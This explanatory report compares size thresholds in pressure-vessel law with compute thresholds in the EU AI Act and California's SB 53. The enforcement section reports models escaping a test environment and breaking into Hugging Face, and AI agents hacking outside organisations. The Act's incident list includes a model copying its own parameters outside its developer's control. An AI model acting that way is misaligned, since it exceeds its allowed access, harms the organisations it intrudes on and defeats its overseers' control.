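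The same vessel filled with cold water would store about 5 joules and would only have to be made according to sound engineering practice. If a buyer wants to use the vessel for several fluids, the maker must classify it for the fluid that puts it in the strictest category. The directive governs equipment when it first goes on sale, so if someone later fills the argon vessel with hydrogen, preventing an accident depends on the instructions, the markings and national workplace rules.

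### Where the numbers came from

The legislative record explains the structure of the limits better than their values. *Pressure equipment* (1993), the European Parliament's summary of the Commission's original proposal, shows that the proposal already had the 0.5 bar floor and procedures that depended on risk. The proposal also made manufacturers solely responsible for equipment with minor risks, which would not carry the conformity marking.

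The main dispute in the record is about which fluids to cover. The European Parliament's *Pressure equipment* (1994) describes an amended proposal that would have excluded equipment for non-dangerous fluids. This would have exempted the argon vessel, along with compressed-air tanks that store enough energy to kill. The Council of member governments kept non-dangerous fluids in the directive, according to the European Parliament's *Pressure equipment* (1996). It also reduced the number of fluid groups from three to two and settled on four categories.

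None of these summaries explains why the limits are 25, 50 or 200 bar-litres. The drafters seem to have chosen the pressure limits so that the lines on the charts would meet at a volume of one litre, where a vessel's pressure in bar equals its product in bar-litres. Category III begins at 200 bar or 200 bar-litres for Group 1 gases, and at 1,000 bar or 1,000 bar-litres for Group 2 gases. The product limits are round numbers, which suggests they came from judgement and negotiation more than from a calculation based on accident records.

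Under Article 45 of the current directive, the Commission can reclassify a type of equipment for "very serious safety reasons", moving it from sound engineering practice into the full requirements or from one category to another. It cannot use this power to change the limits or bring in equipment below 0.5 bar.

According to the *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020), the Commission had never used its power to reclassify equipment under the 2014 directive by October 2020. It wanted to keep the power because national authorities periodically reported safety concerns about novel products. There may have been no reclassifications because the limits work well, or because few problems meet such a demanding test.

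The Commission has since begun a broader review. *Survey on PED Directive* (September 2024), a notice from Eurovent, a trade association for ventilation and cooling equipment, reported that the Commission was evaluating both pressure directives, including their effectiveness and efficiency. The Commission does not appear to have published findings.

One possible outcome is the repeal of the separate law for simple vessels. Pneurop (2026), which represents makers of compressed-air equipment, strongly opposes repeal and warns of safety concerns and significantly higher costs from new conformity assessments. If the Pressure Equipment Directive covered those vessels under its present limits, a 24-litre air tank at 10 bar would be in category II, like the argon vessel.

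## One vessel under different state and national laws

One example is a steel tank built to hold argon, with a volume of 4 cubic feet (113 litres) and a design pressure of 200 psi (13.8 bar). It might be 18 inches across and 27 inches long. Its pressure-volume product is 800 psi-cubic feet, or about 1,560 bar-litres. By the stored-energy formula, a burst would release about 165 kilojoules, ten times the energy at which NIST's neutron laboratory sends an experiment to its hazard committee.

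ASME's Division 1 covers the tank because its pressure is above 15 psi and it is more than six inches across. The tank is small enough for the "UM" mark, so in most cases the maker can build it without an independent inspector. But whether the maker has to follow Division 1 depends on where the owner installs the tank.

### American states

This vessel is exempt in Maine. *MRS Title 32, §15102. Exemptions* exempts vessels of up to 5 cubic feet and 250 psi, vessels of up to 1.5 cubic feet and 600 psi, and vessels no more than six inches across. The first two limits match the top and bottom rows of ASME's UM table.

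Maine did not copy the middle row of that table or the rule that lets makers interpolate, which produces odd results. For example, Maine covers a 3-cubic-foot tank at 300 psi because it exceeds the pressure limit of the first exemption and the volume limit of the second. That tank's pressure times its volume is 900 psi-cubic feet, yet Maine exempts a tank at the limits of the first exemption, where the product is 1,250.

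Maine also exempts vessels with an operating pressure of 15 psi or less, whereas ASME uses design pressure. A large tank designed for 20 psi but operated at 14 psi would be within ASME's scope and outside Maine's law.

Other states set different exemption thresholds, according to the entries they supply to the National Board. Alaska exempts any unfired vessel of 5 cubic feet or less at any pressure, so the argon tank would stay exempt there even at 2,000 psi. Alaska is stricter at low pressures, because its 15 psi exemption does not apply in places of public assembly. That restriction accounts for how many people a burst could hurt, which neither pressure nor volume measures.

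Arkansas also exempts vessels of 5 cubic feet or less but, judging by its entry, it appears to exempt air tanks only up to 12 gallons (1.6 cubic feet) and 150 psi. Alabama is more lenient with air than with other gases. It has the same three size limits as Maine but also exempts air storage tanks of up to 16 cubic feet and under 250 psi. An air tank near both of those limits has a pressure-volume product of about 7,800 bar-litres, five times that of the argon tank.

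Arizona's entry lists no exemption for size or pressure. It exempts vessels in private homes and small apartment buildings, those regulated by the federal government and those on Indian reservations. Outside those categories, the argon tank would have to meet the ASME code and carry a National Board registration, unless Arizona also applies ASME's own exemptions. The entry's inspection schedule covers only boilers, water heaters and steam kettles, so it is less clear how often anyone would inspect the tank afterwards.

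Federal rules can override a state exemption. A Coast Guard regulation, eCFR's *§ 54.01-5 Scope (modifies U-1 and U-2)*, requires a U or UM stamp even on pressure vessels smaller than 5 cubic feet, and has separate requirements for those with hazardous contents. A tank that needs no stamp in a Maine workshop could therefore need one on a ship in a Maine harbour.

Some states have had no general law on pressure vessels. *Polyethylene Wax Processing Facility Explosion and Fire* (2006), a case study from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), names eleven that did not require compliance with Section VIII, including Texas, Florida and Michigan. In May 2017 the insurer FM Global gave CSB a list of twelve states without "pressure vessel codes". Ten states are on both lists. Arizona is missing from the 2017 list, and by 2020 its National Board entry included Section VIII. The 2017 list also includes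 Idaho and Wyoming, although the 2006 study had noted that Wyoming required vessels to conform to the ASME code.

The lists probably differ partly because a state can regulate how makers build vessels without inspecting them later. The National Board's table of required stamps, *ASME Requirements* (2024), shows vessel stamps for Wyoming but only boiler and valve stamps for South Dakota and West Virginia. It also shows the U stamp for Texas, so the older lists may be out of date for that state. Florida regulates pressure vessels through its building code, according to a National Board map (2024).

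### Europe, Canada, Japan and China

In the European Union, a tank with 1,560 bar-litres of a Group 2 gas belongs in category III. To sell the tank in Germany, the maker therefore needs outside approval of the tank's design or of its own quality system, even though Maine does not regulate the same tank.

Britain wrote the same product limits into its own law for makers, and has separate rules for people who use pressure equipment at work. *The Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000* (2000) exempt a system from several duties if the pressure times volume of every vessel in it is less than 250 bar-litres. The most important of these is the duty to have a written scheme of examination, which sets out what a qualified person must examine and how often. The exemption does not apply to steam, and it does not remove the duty to operate the system safely.

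HSE's *Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000 (PSSR)*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, confirms that the rules cover any compressed gas at more than 0.5 bar. At 1,560 bar-litres, the argon tank is well over the limit for the exception, so its user needs a written scheme and an examination before using it. The 24-litre argon vessel discussed earlier, at 240 bar-litres, is just under the limit, so its user needs no written scheme, even though an outside body takes part in its manufacture.

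Before 2000, the exception depended only on the vessel with the largest volume. A system with a 400-litre tank at 0.6 bar and a 20-litre bottle at 200 bar could have qualified, because the tank's pressure times its volume is 240 bar-litres, even though the bottle's is 4,000. The current rule applies the limit to each vessel.

Ontario's *O. Reg. 220/01* applies one set of exemptions to design, construction and use. It exempts vessels of 42.5 litres or less, those six inches or less across, and those at 15 psi or less. The argon tank is too big for the first exemption, so the maker has to register a design bearing a professional engineer's seal. An inspector has to check the tank before anyone uses it, and the owner must arrange periodic inspections.

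Japan and China combine minimum pressures with minimum dimensions. Japanese Law Translation's *Order for Enforcement of Industrial Safety and Health Act* (1972) defines a "class-2 pressure vessel" as one that holds gas at 2 bar or more and has a volume of at least 40 litres. A drum at that pressure also counts if it is at least 200 millimetres across and at least a metre long, even though its volume may be only 31 litres. The argon tank meets this definition, but Japan has a separate law for high-pressure gas, and an exporter would have to find out which law governs the tank.

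China's catalogue of special equipment, *特种设备目录* (2022), covers fixed gas vessels with a working pressure of at least 1 bar, a volume of at least 30 litres and an inside diameter of at least 150 millimetres. It covers gas cylinders with a pressure of at least 2 bar and a product of pressure and volume of at least 10 bar-litres. A draft of the country's technical rules for fixed vessels, *固定式压力容器安全技术规程* (2025), keeps the same three limits.

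The table gives the main size limits for a gas like argon. The fourth column gives the pressure limit multiplied by the volume limit. It has no figure for laws that limit only one of the two.

| Law | Governs | Size limit | Product at the limit (bar-litres) | Argon tank (1,560 bar-litres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASME Division 1 | making | exempt at 15 psi or less, or six inches across or less | none | covered |
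| Maine | making and use | exempt up to 5 cubic feet and 250 psi | 2,440 | exempt |
| Maine | making and use | exempt up to 1.5 cubic feet and 600 psi | 1,760 | exempt under the row above |
| Alaska | making and use | exempt up to 5 cubic feet, or six inches across | none | exempt |
| Arkansas | making and use | exempt up to 5 cubic feet | none | exempt |
| Arizona | making and use | none listed | none | covered |
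| European Union | making | full requirements above 50 bar-litres | 50 | category III |
| Britain | use | examination duties from 250 bar-litres | 250 | covered |
| Ontario | making and use | exempt up to 42.5 litres, or six inches across | none | covered |
| Japan, class 2 | making and use | covered from 2 bar and 40 litres | 80 | meets the definition |
| China, fixed vessels | making and use | covered from 1 bar, 30 litres and 150 mm across | 30 | covered |

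The places that cover the argon tank do not always cover more dangerous vessels. The 20-foot cylinder that ASME exempts has about five times the argon tank's pressure-volume product, but Ontario exempts it too, because it is only six inches wide. Arkansas exempts it because its volume is just under 4 cubic feet. China covers the cylinder because its width, 152.4 millimetres, is just over the 150-millimetre limit.

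### Are most states stricter than the ASME code?

The task group behind ASME's 2014 proposal said that most states had "more restrictive" rules than Division 1, but it published no count. Its examples included limits on pressure and temperature. They also included exemptions for vessels used in domestic supply, which are an odd example of a more restrictive rule.

The state laws described here give the claim only limited support. Maine exempts everything within ASME's two main limits, plus larger vessels that meet its volume rules. Alabama cannot cover more than ASME does, because it exempts any equipment outside the scope of Section VIII.

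Alaska and Arkansas are stricter than ASME in some respects and looser in others. Arkansas lists no six-inch exemption, so it covers a narrow tube if the volume is more than 5 cubic feet, but it leaves out many compact tanks that ASME covers. Of the five states, only Arizona looks stricter overall. The five are not a representative sample. If about eleven others had no vessel law, roughly two-thirds of the remaining states would have to be stricter than ASME for a majority of all fifty to be stricter. That seems unlikely if a state has to be stricter overall, though it may be true if a state counts as stricter whenever it covers anything that ASME leaves out.

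The task group could still have been right to expect little immediate effect. Maine and Alaska have their own six-inch exemptions, so the proposal would have changed little there, even though their laws are looser than the code in other ways.

Alabama's own exemption for water vessels stops at 120 gallons, so a 200-gallon tank of cold water at 100 psi does not qualify. Unless another exemption applies, the tank is outside state law only because ASME excludes cold-water vessels from Section VIII. If ASME had ended that exclusion and Alabama had adopted the new edition, the tank would have come under state law without a vote in the legislature.

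### What makers do about it

A company that sells the argon tank across the United States can put a UM mark on every one, including those for Maine that do not legally need it. Buyers in exempt states then pay for some compliance their law does not require, but the maker needs only one design and one production line, and an owner can move the tank to another state more easily. A full U stamp costs more because it requires an independent inspector, but it may be the safer choice for some markets. Arkansas, for instance, requires an inspector with a National Board commission to examine covered vessels at the factory.

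This works less well across national borders. An ASME stamp does not replace the European procedure for category III, and Ontario requires its own registration. According to *Exporting Pressure Equipment to Japan*, a page by the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, exported equipment must meet Japanese requirements, and the approval procedure depends on the equipment's classification. A maker can often use the same steel shell for several markets but must still pay for separate reviews and paperwork.

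A manufacturer cannot always build a vessel to the strictest rule and mark it for every market, because the EU prohibits CE marking on vessels below its size and pressure limits.

The Government of Canada's *Regulatory Reconciliation and Cooperation Table* (2025) says that pressure equipment designs in Canada used to go through seven separate application and review processes, which it calls "duplicative, costly and time-consuming". Nine provinces and territories, including Ontario and Quebec, agreed to accept a single review.

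The Canadian provinces' agreement to recognise one another's design assessments took effect on 1 January 2020, according to *CRN Reconciliation*, a page from British Columbia's safety regulator, Technical Safety BC. Makers had complained about long assessments, delays and review criteria that varied between provinces. They still have to register a design wherever customers will use the equipment.

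Alberta did not join them at first. CPA's *Alberta will be on board with CRN harmonization once adequate approval process*, a trade association's report of a meeting with provincial officials, explains that once one province had verified a vessel, no other province could review its criteria. The officials worried that uses and safety requirements might differ between provinces. Their concern has some merit, because under mutual recognition a weak review in one province lets a design into all the others. But most of the cost in Canada seems to have come from repeating the same review, and the provinces could avoid that without agreeing on a common size limit.

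### Accidents

The CSB has investigated several explosions in which differences between jurisdictions played some part. In December 2004 a tank 12 feet across and 50 feet long exploded at the Marcus Oil plant in Houston, throwing steel fragments up to a quarter of a mile and injuring firefighters and residents. Workers had cut a hole in one end to install a steam pipe and then welded a plate over the hole. The weld went less than a quarter of the way through the metal.

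Texas did not require Marcus Oil to follow the ASME code or the National Board's repair code. CSB found that the repair code would have required a weld as strong as the original and a pressure test with water before the tank went back into use. Houston's building ordinance did require new tanks of this kind to meet the ASME code, but the city never checked, and the ordinance did not apply the repair code to them. In 2006, CSB urged the city to adopt the pressure vessel code. CSB's *Safety Message* later criticized Houston for not doing so and cited a 2008 heat exchanger explosion that killed a supervisor.

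A fatal explosion in Louisville, Kentucky, in 2003 involved a tank that had crossed a state line. The owner, D.D. Williamson, had brought two used tanks to its caramel plant in the 1980s. CSB's *Board Approves Final Report on Last Year's Explosion at D.D. Williamson* says that nobody had inspected, certified or registered them before they entered Kentucky, although state law required this. The company ran them above 15 psi without emergency relief valves. Kentucky's threshold covered the tank, but the state had no way of knowing that the tank had arrived.

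The deadliest of these accidents happened in St. Louis in 2017, when a hot-water tank in the steam system at the Loy-Lange Box Company exploded and killed four people. Corrosion had thinned part of the tank's quarter-inch wall to about a hundredth of an inch. Missouri lets cities replace the state's vessel rules with their own, and St. Louis had done so. The city required annual inspections but did not specify what inspectors should check. The CSB found no evidence that the company had obtained an installation permit or that the city had inspected the tank when it was new.

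State rules might not have prevented the explosion, because Missouri required only an external inspection every two years and the corrosion was on the inside. The local exemption did affect the insurer, FM Global, which cited the city's code as its reason for not inspecting the plant. CSB concluded that nothing in the code prevented FM Global from doing so. St. Louis amended its ordinance in October 2025 to align inspections with the National Board's inspection code, according to CSB's *Board Action Report Notation Item 2026 17* (2026).

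None of these reports lists an exemption for small or low-pressure vessels as a cause. The tanks in Houston and Louisville failed after their owners ignored rules or the law did not regulate repairs, and the one in St. Louis corroded for years under a law that already covered it. These accidents are evidence for having a vessel law and enforcing it, but they do not show whether 50 bar-litres is a better limit than 2,440. Accidents with exempt vessels would be better evidence, but they are harder to find. A small tank that injures one person in a workshop is unlikely to prompt a federal investigation, and where the law exempts it, the state may have no record of the tank.

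## The EU AI Act's 10^25 threshold

Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be among the most capable, which gives its developer the heaviest duties. The developer may dispute the presumption, and the European Commission can impose the same duties on the developer of a model below the threshold. The threshold is therefore less decisive than the 15 psi and six-inch limits in ASME's code.

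The Act calls the responsible company the provider. A provider develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it in the EU under its own name, even if the model is free and the company is based elsewhere. Only the Commission enforces these rules, through its AI Office, so a provider does not face different regulators in different member states.

### General-purpose models and the 10^23 figure

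The 10^25 threshold applies only to general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The language models behind chatbots are the typical case. The definition contains no number, so the European Commission supplied one in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or images or video from a written prompt.

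The figure comes from a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, which associates generality with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of data. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight models of very roughly that size and got results from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. Compute depends on data as well as size, so a model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below 10^23, while one with 600 million exceeds it because it was trained on eleven times as much data.

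Training compute above 10^23 FLOP is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP exceeds that figure and can generate text, but it is not general-purpose because it does one narrow job. In exceptional cases, a model below 10^23 FLOP counts as general-purpose because it performs well at many tasks. The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

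As with European vessels, the duties rise in steps:

| Training compute | Commission's starting assumption | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10^23 FLOP | not general-purpose | none from this part of the Act |
| above 10^23, if the model generates language, images or video | general-purpose | technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data |
| above 10^25, if general-purpose | general-purpose with systemic risk | all of the above, plus risk assessment, incident reports and security |

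Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from most of the documentation in the middle row. They lose that exemption if the model has systemic risk, so crossing 10^25 adds more requirements for them than for a company that keeps its model private.

### The presumption and how to rebut it

Under the Act, a "systemic risk" is one that is specific to the most capable models, could significantly affect the EU market (for example, by harming public health, safety or fundamental rights), and could spread widely as other companies build on the model. A model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Under Article 51, the Commission presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities.

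The legal test is therefore how capable a model is compared with the best models, and compute is a proxy for this. The Commission expects the required level of capability to rise over time. A provider's case for exempting a model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP could go from weak to strong in two years if other companies' models improve. Pressure vessels are different, because the energy stored in a 24-litre tank at 10 bar does not depend on how large other tanks become.

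The Commission expects a provider to estimate a model's total training compute before training starts, because large training runs need chips that companies reserve well in advance. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, stating the estimate to two significant digits and the method used to calculate it. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep track of the total, because later training may take the model over the threshold.

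The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30 per cent. The gap between the two estimates for Llama 3.1 405B falls within that margin. With that margin, a provider could honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP, use 1.04 × 10^25 and not realise that it had to notify the Commission.

A provider may submit arguments with its notification that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof. The most direct argument is that the model isn't among the most advanced, and the European Commission wants test results to support this, or forecasts if training is unfinished. The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25. The procedure seems most useful to developers who trained a model inefficiently or for a limited range of tasks.

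A provider cannot rebut the presumption that its model poses systemic risk by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission regards safeguards as a way of meeting the duties that apply to such models, and a model that needs them still presents the risk. Similarly, a thick wall does not exempt a tank from the Pressure Equipment Directive.

The duties continue after a provider files an argument and end only when the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted the argument. This removes most of the incentive to file a weak case to gain time. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

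### Designating a model below the threshold

Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate a model as having systemic risk, whatever its training compute, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria. As reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, they begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset and the amount of training compute, and later include test results and the number of users.

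A provider must wait six months before asking the Commission to reassess a designation, and must give reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months.

The Commission has to find capable models below the threshold before it can designate them. Nobody has to notify it about a general-purpose model below 10^25, so it relies on its own monitoring, the scientific panel and documents it can request from providers. It has the least information about free and open-source models, whose providers are exempt from keeping most of those documents.

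### What coverage requires

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The Commission considers a model's life to begin when the main training run starts, and the duty to assess risk continues through release and use. Serious incidents include major cyberattacks, theft of a model's parameters, and cases in which a model copies its own parameters outside its developer's control.

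The Act does not require a provider to get an independent body's approval before releasing a model. In this respect, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is more like a category I vessel, whose maker declares its own conformity, than a category IV vessel. The main difference is that the Commission can demand access to the model and test it.

Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the AI Office has judged adequate. Those that choose another method have to explain it and can expect more requests for information. A European technical standard would protect providers more than the code does, because the Commission would have to presume that those following it were complying. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write one for general-purpose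 models.

ASME's scope limits come with detailed construction rules, but the EU set the scope of its rules for AI models before any detailed technical standards existed.

### What counts towards the total

The 10^25 figure refers to "cumulative" compute. The European Commission's general rule is to include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, with these examples:

| Counts | Does not need to count |
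|---|---|
| the main training run and later tuning | safety tests and other evaluations |
| generating artificial training data that stays private | generating artificial data that anyone can access |
| training earlier models whose parameters go into the new one | training a larger model that the new one learns from |
| | experiments that only teach the researchers something |
| | training separate models that score the new model's answers |

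The total also includes compute used to generate data that is later discarded. If a developer generates 100 practice answers and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. Every operation counts equally regardless of numerical precision, so using shorter, less exact numbers that chips can process faster does not reduce the total.

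The least obvious exclusion is for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a large model, then 3 × 10^24 to generate answers from it and train a smaller model on them. Only the 3 × 10^24 counts toward the smaller model's total, which is well below the threshold, though the smaller model may have acquired much of the larger one's ability. If the company had instead built the second model from the first one's parameters, the 5 × 10^25 would also count.

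A practical reason for the exclusion is that a developer who distills another company's model often cannot know how much compute went into that model. But the exclusion also means the Commission has to use its power of designation to cover a strong distilled model.

### When a modified model counts as a new one

The Commission always treats a model that its original provider trains further as the same model, so the additional compute is added to the old total. If a company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later uses another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to improve it, the model crosses the threshold and the company has to notify the Commission.

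The Commission normally treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, equivalent to training the whole model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. A company could therefore use more than 10^25 FLOP to modify Meta's model without becoming responsible for the result. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach a third and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

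If the second company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit becomes a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. A company that exceeds the limit with a systemic-risk model takes on all the Article 55 duties.

The Commission chose a relative limit because the same amount of new data takes more compute to process in a large model than in a small one. This seems to leave a gap just below 10^25. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.2 × 10^24, the total is 1.02 × 10^25. The second company has used less than a third of the original compute, so it does not normally become a provider, and the first company's model remains below the threshold. Neither would have to notify the Commission. The Pressure Equipment Directive has a similar gap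 for small bottles joined into one unit. The Commission could still designate the model, or treat the second company as a provider, since the one-third rule is only indicative.

### How many models exceed the threshold

In spring 2026, some secondary reports put the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at 12, while others put it at more than 30. The higher figure matches Epoch AI's list of 33 publicly disclosed models with an estimated training compute of at least 10^25 FLOP. The lower figure may be a count of companies, because the 33 models come from 12 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, France's Mistral and China's ByteDance.

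A strict count of models would also come out much lower than 33, because the estimates vary in quality:

| Epoch AI's confidence | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| high precision | 9 | Llama 3.1 405B |
| low precision | 14 | GPT-4 |
| speculative | 10 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

When developers disclose too little to calculate a model's compute directly, Epoch AI often estimates it from the model's test scores. It checked this method on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a language model from China, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so an official who relied on test scores would have put the model on the wrong side of the threshold. Epoch AI lists 22 more models that it thinks are below 10^25 but cannot confidently rule out.

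Epoch AI's list is not a register of models that the EU regulates. It includes one that Meta was still training and two Inflection models at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which may not exceed the threshold. It also leaves out variants that developers built on top of a listed model. The Commission, which receives the notifications, does not appear to have published its own list.

The current total is almost certainly higher than 33, because Epoch AI's list stops at around mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 forecast, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that "a handful of companies" were developing such models, and described 10^25 as the level that the Act "initially" set to capture the most advanced ones. The presumption now covers many models that are no longer close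 to the most advanced, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which was released in 2023 and is at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, which is legislation it adopts under powers granted by the main law, but there is no sign that it has done so. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the law. The threshold appears to have survived. The 10^25 presumption had applied since August 2025, and an independent guide to the amendments, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, counts eleven changes and concludes that "nothing already in force was rolled back".

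### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks and have a model taken off the market. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million, or up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million. Models on the market before 2 August 2025, including nearly everything on Epoch AI's list, have until August 2027 to comply.

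The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each model Epoch AI had counted a year earlier. Each evaluation can take weeks of specialist work, so the unit presumably has to choose which models to examine closely.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The classification therefore already affects which questions a provider has to answer. The office also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower channel.

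A series of accidents has put more pressure on the Commission than the paperwork has. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

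By October the Commission was investigating two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The doubt arises because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. If that exclusion covers escaped models, an unreleased model could break into another company's computers without its developer breaching Article 55, even if its training compute was a hundred times the threshold.

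The Commission could draw on its own guidelines for two arguments that the Act applies to a model before release. The guidelines count the main training run as the start of a model's regulated life, which suggests that a provider's duties begin well before release. They also treat some internal use as placing a model on the market, for instance if the model is essential to a service that the company sells. These arguments are fairly strong for a model that the company later releases in the EU, but weaker for one that never leaves the laboratory. Similarly, national workplace safety law, not the Pressure Equipment Directive, covers a tank that bursts in its maker's own test bay.

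Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked the two companies for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to go beyond information requests and use evaluations, fines and market removal where necessary. Judging by the letter, the Commission had not yet taken those steps against either company.

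The letter also objects that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and it calls for the EU to be able to verify claims about compute. The scope threshold has the same problem, because the provider supplies the number that determines whether it has those duties. An inspector who doubts a vessel maker's figures can measure the tank, but the AI Office needs the developer's own records of its chips and training runs to check a model's training compute. Outside estimates like Epoch AI's are too rough to show whether a model near the threshold is above or below it.

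## US laws that join compute to revenue or spending

American rules for the most advanced AI models start at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Three states reserve their heaviest duties for developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a bill in Congress would combine revenue with spending. Two companies could therefore train identical models and have different duties, whereas the EU's presumption does not depend on the developer's size.

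### Where 10^26 came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Integer operations are arithmetic on whole numbers, and some chips also use them for AI. Companies had to describe their training plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was interim, and Commerce could replace it.

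The order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The Pressure Equipment Directive similarly sets lower limits for dangerous gases.

The order contained no explanation for either figure. Epoch AI estimates that 10^26 operations is about five times the training compute of GPT-4, so the threshold was probably higher than the training compute of any model then on the market. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

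By then, California's legislators had borrowed the figure and added a cost threshold. Their bill SB 1047 (2024) would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. *California's SB 53*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data-policy think tank, lists SB 1047's requirements, including a full shutdown capability, safety protocols before training, and annual audits by outsiders.

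The cost test would have made little difference at first. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so training a model with 10^26 FLOP would take about 81 million hours on the same chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $162 million. Nearly any model that exceeded the compute limit would also have exceeded the cost limit until the price of computing fell by more than a third.

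Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected in part that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

### California's SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced a much lighter bill, SB 53, in 2025. Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is much the same as the EU's general-purpose model.

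The total includes later tuning as well as the original training run, according to the statutory text that the California Department of Technology reproduces. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used that much computing power to train the model, or intends to. A company that lightly tunes someone else's frontier model therefore does not appear to become a frontier developer, however capable the resulting model is. A developer that plans to pass 10^26 falls under the law as soon as training starts.

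Revenue then determines how much the developer must do. A frontier developer counts as a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

| Developer | Main duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | publish a basic report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk; protect staff who report dangers |
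| Large frontier developer | all of the above; publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk; publish summaries of its risk assessments; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use |

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be one of the listed types, such as the model helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

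The basic report includes the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Only developers above the revenue threshold must also publish an assessment of whether their models could cause a catastrophe, which is the danger the law is meant to address.

An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million. Legislators raised it to $500 million "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for the final hearing. The same amendments dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Two industry groups still opposed the bill, and three more, including the California Chamber of Commerce, said they would oppose it without further changes.

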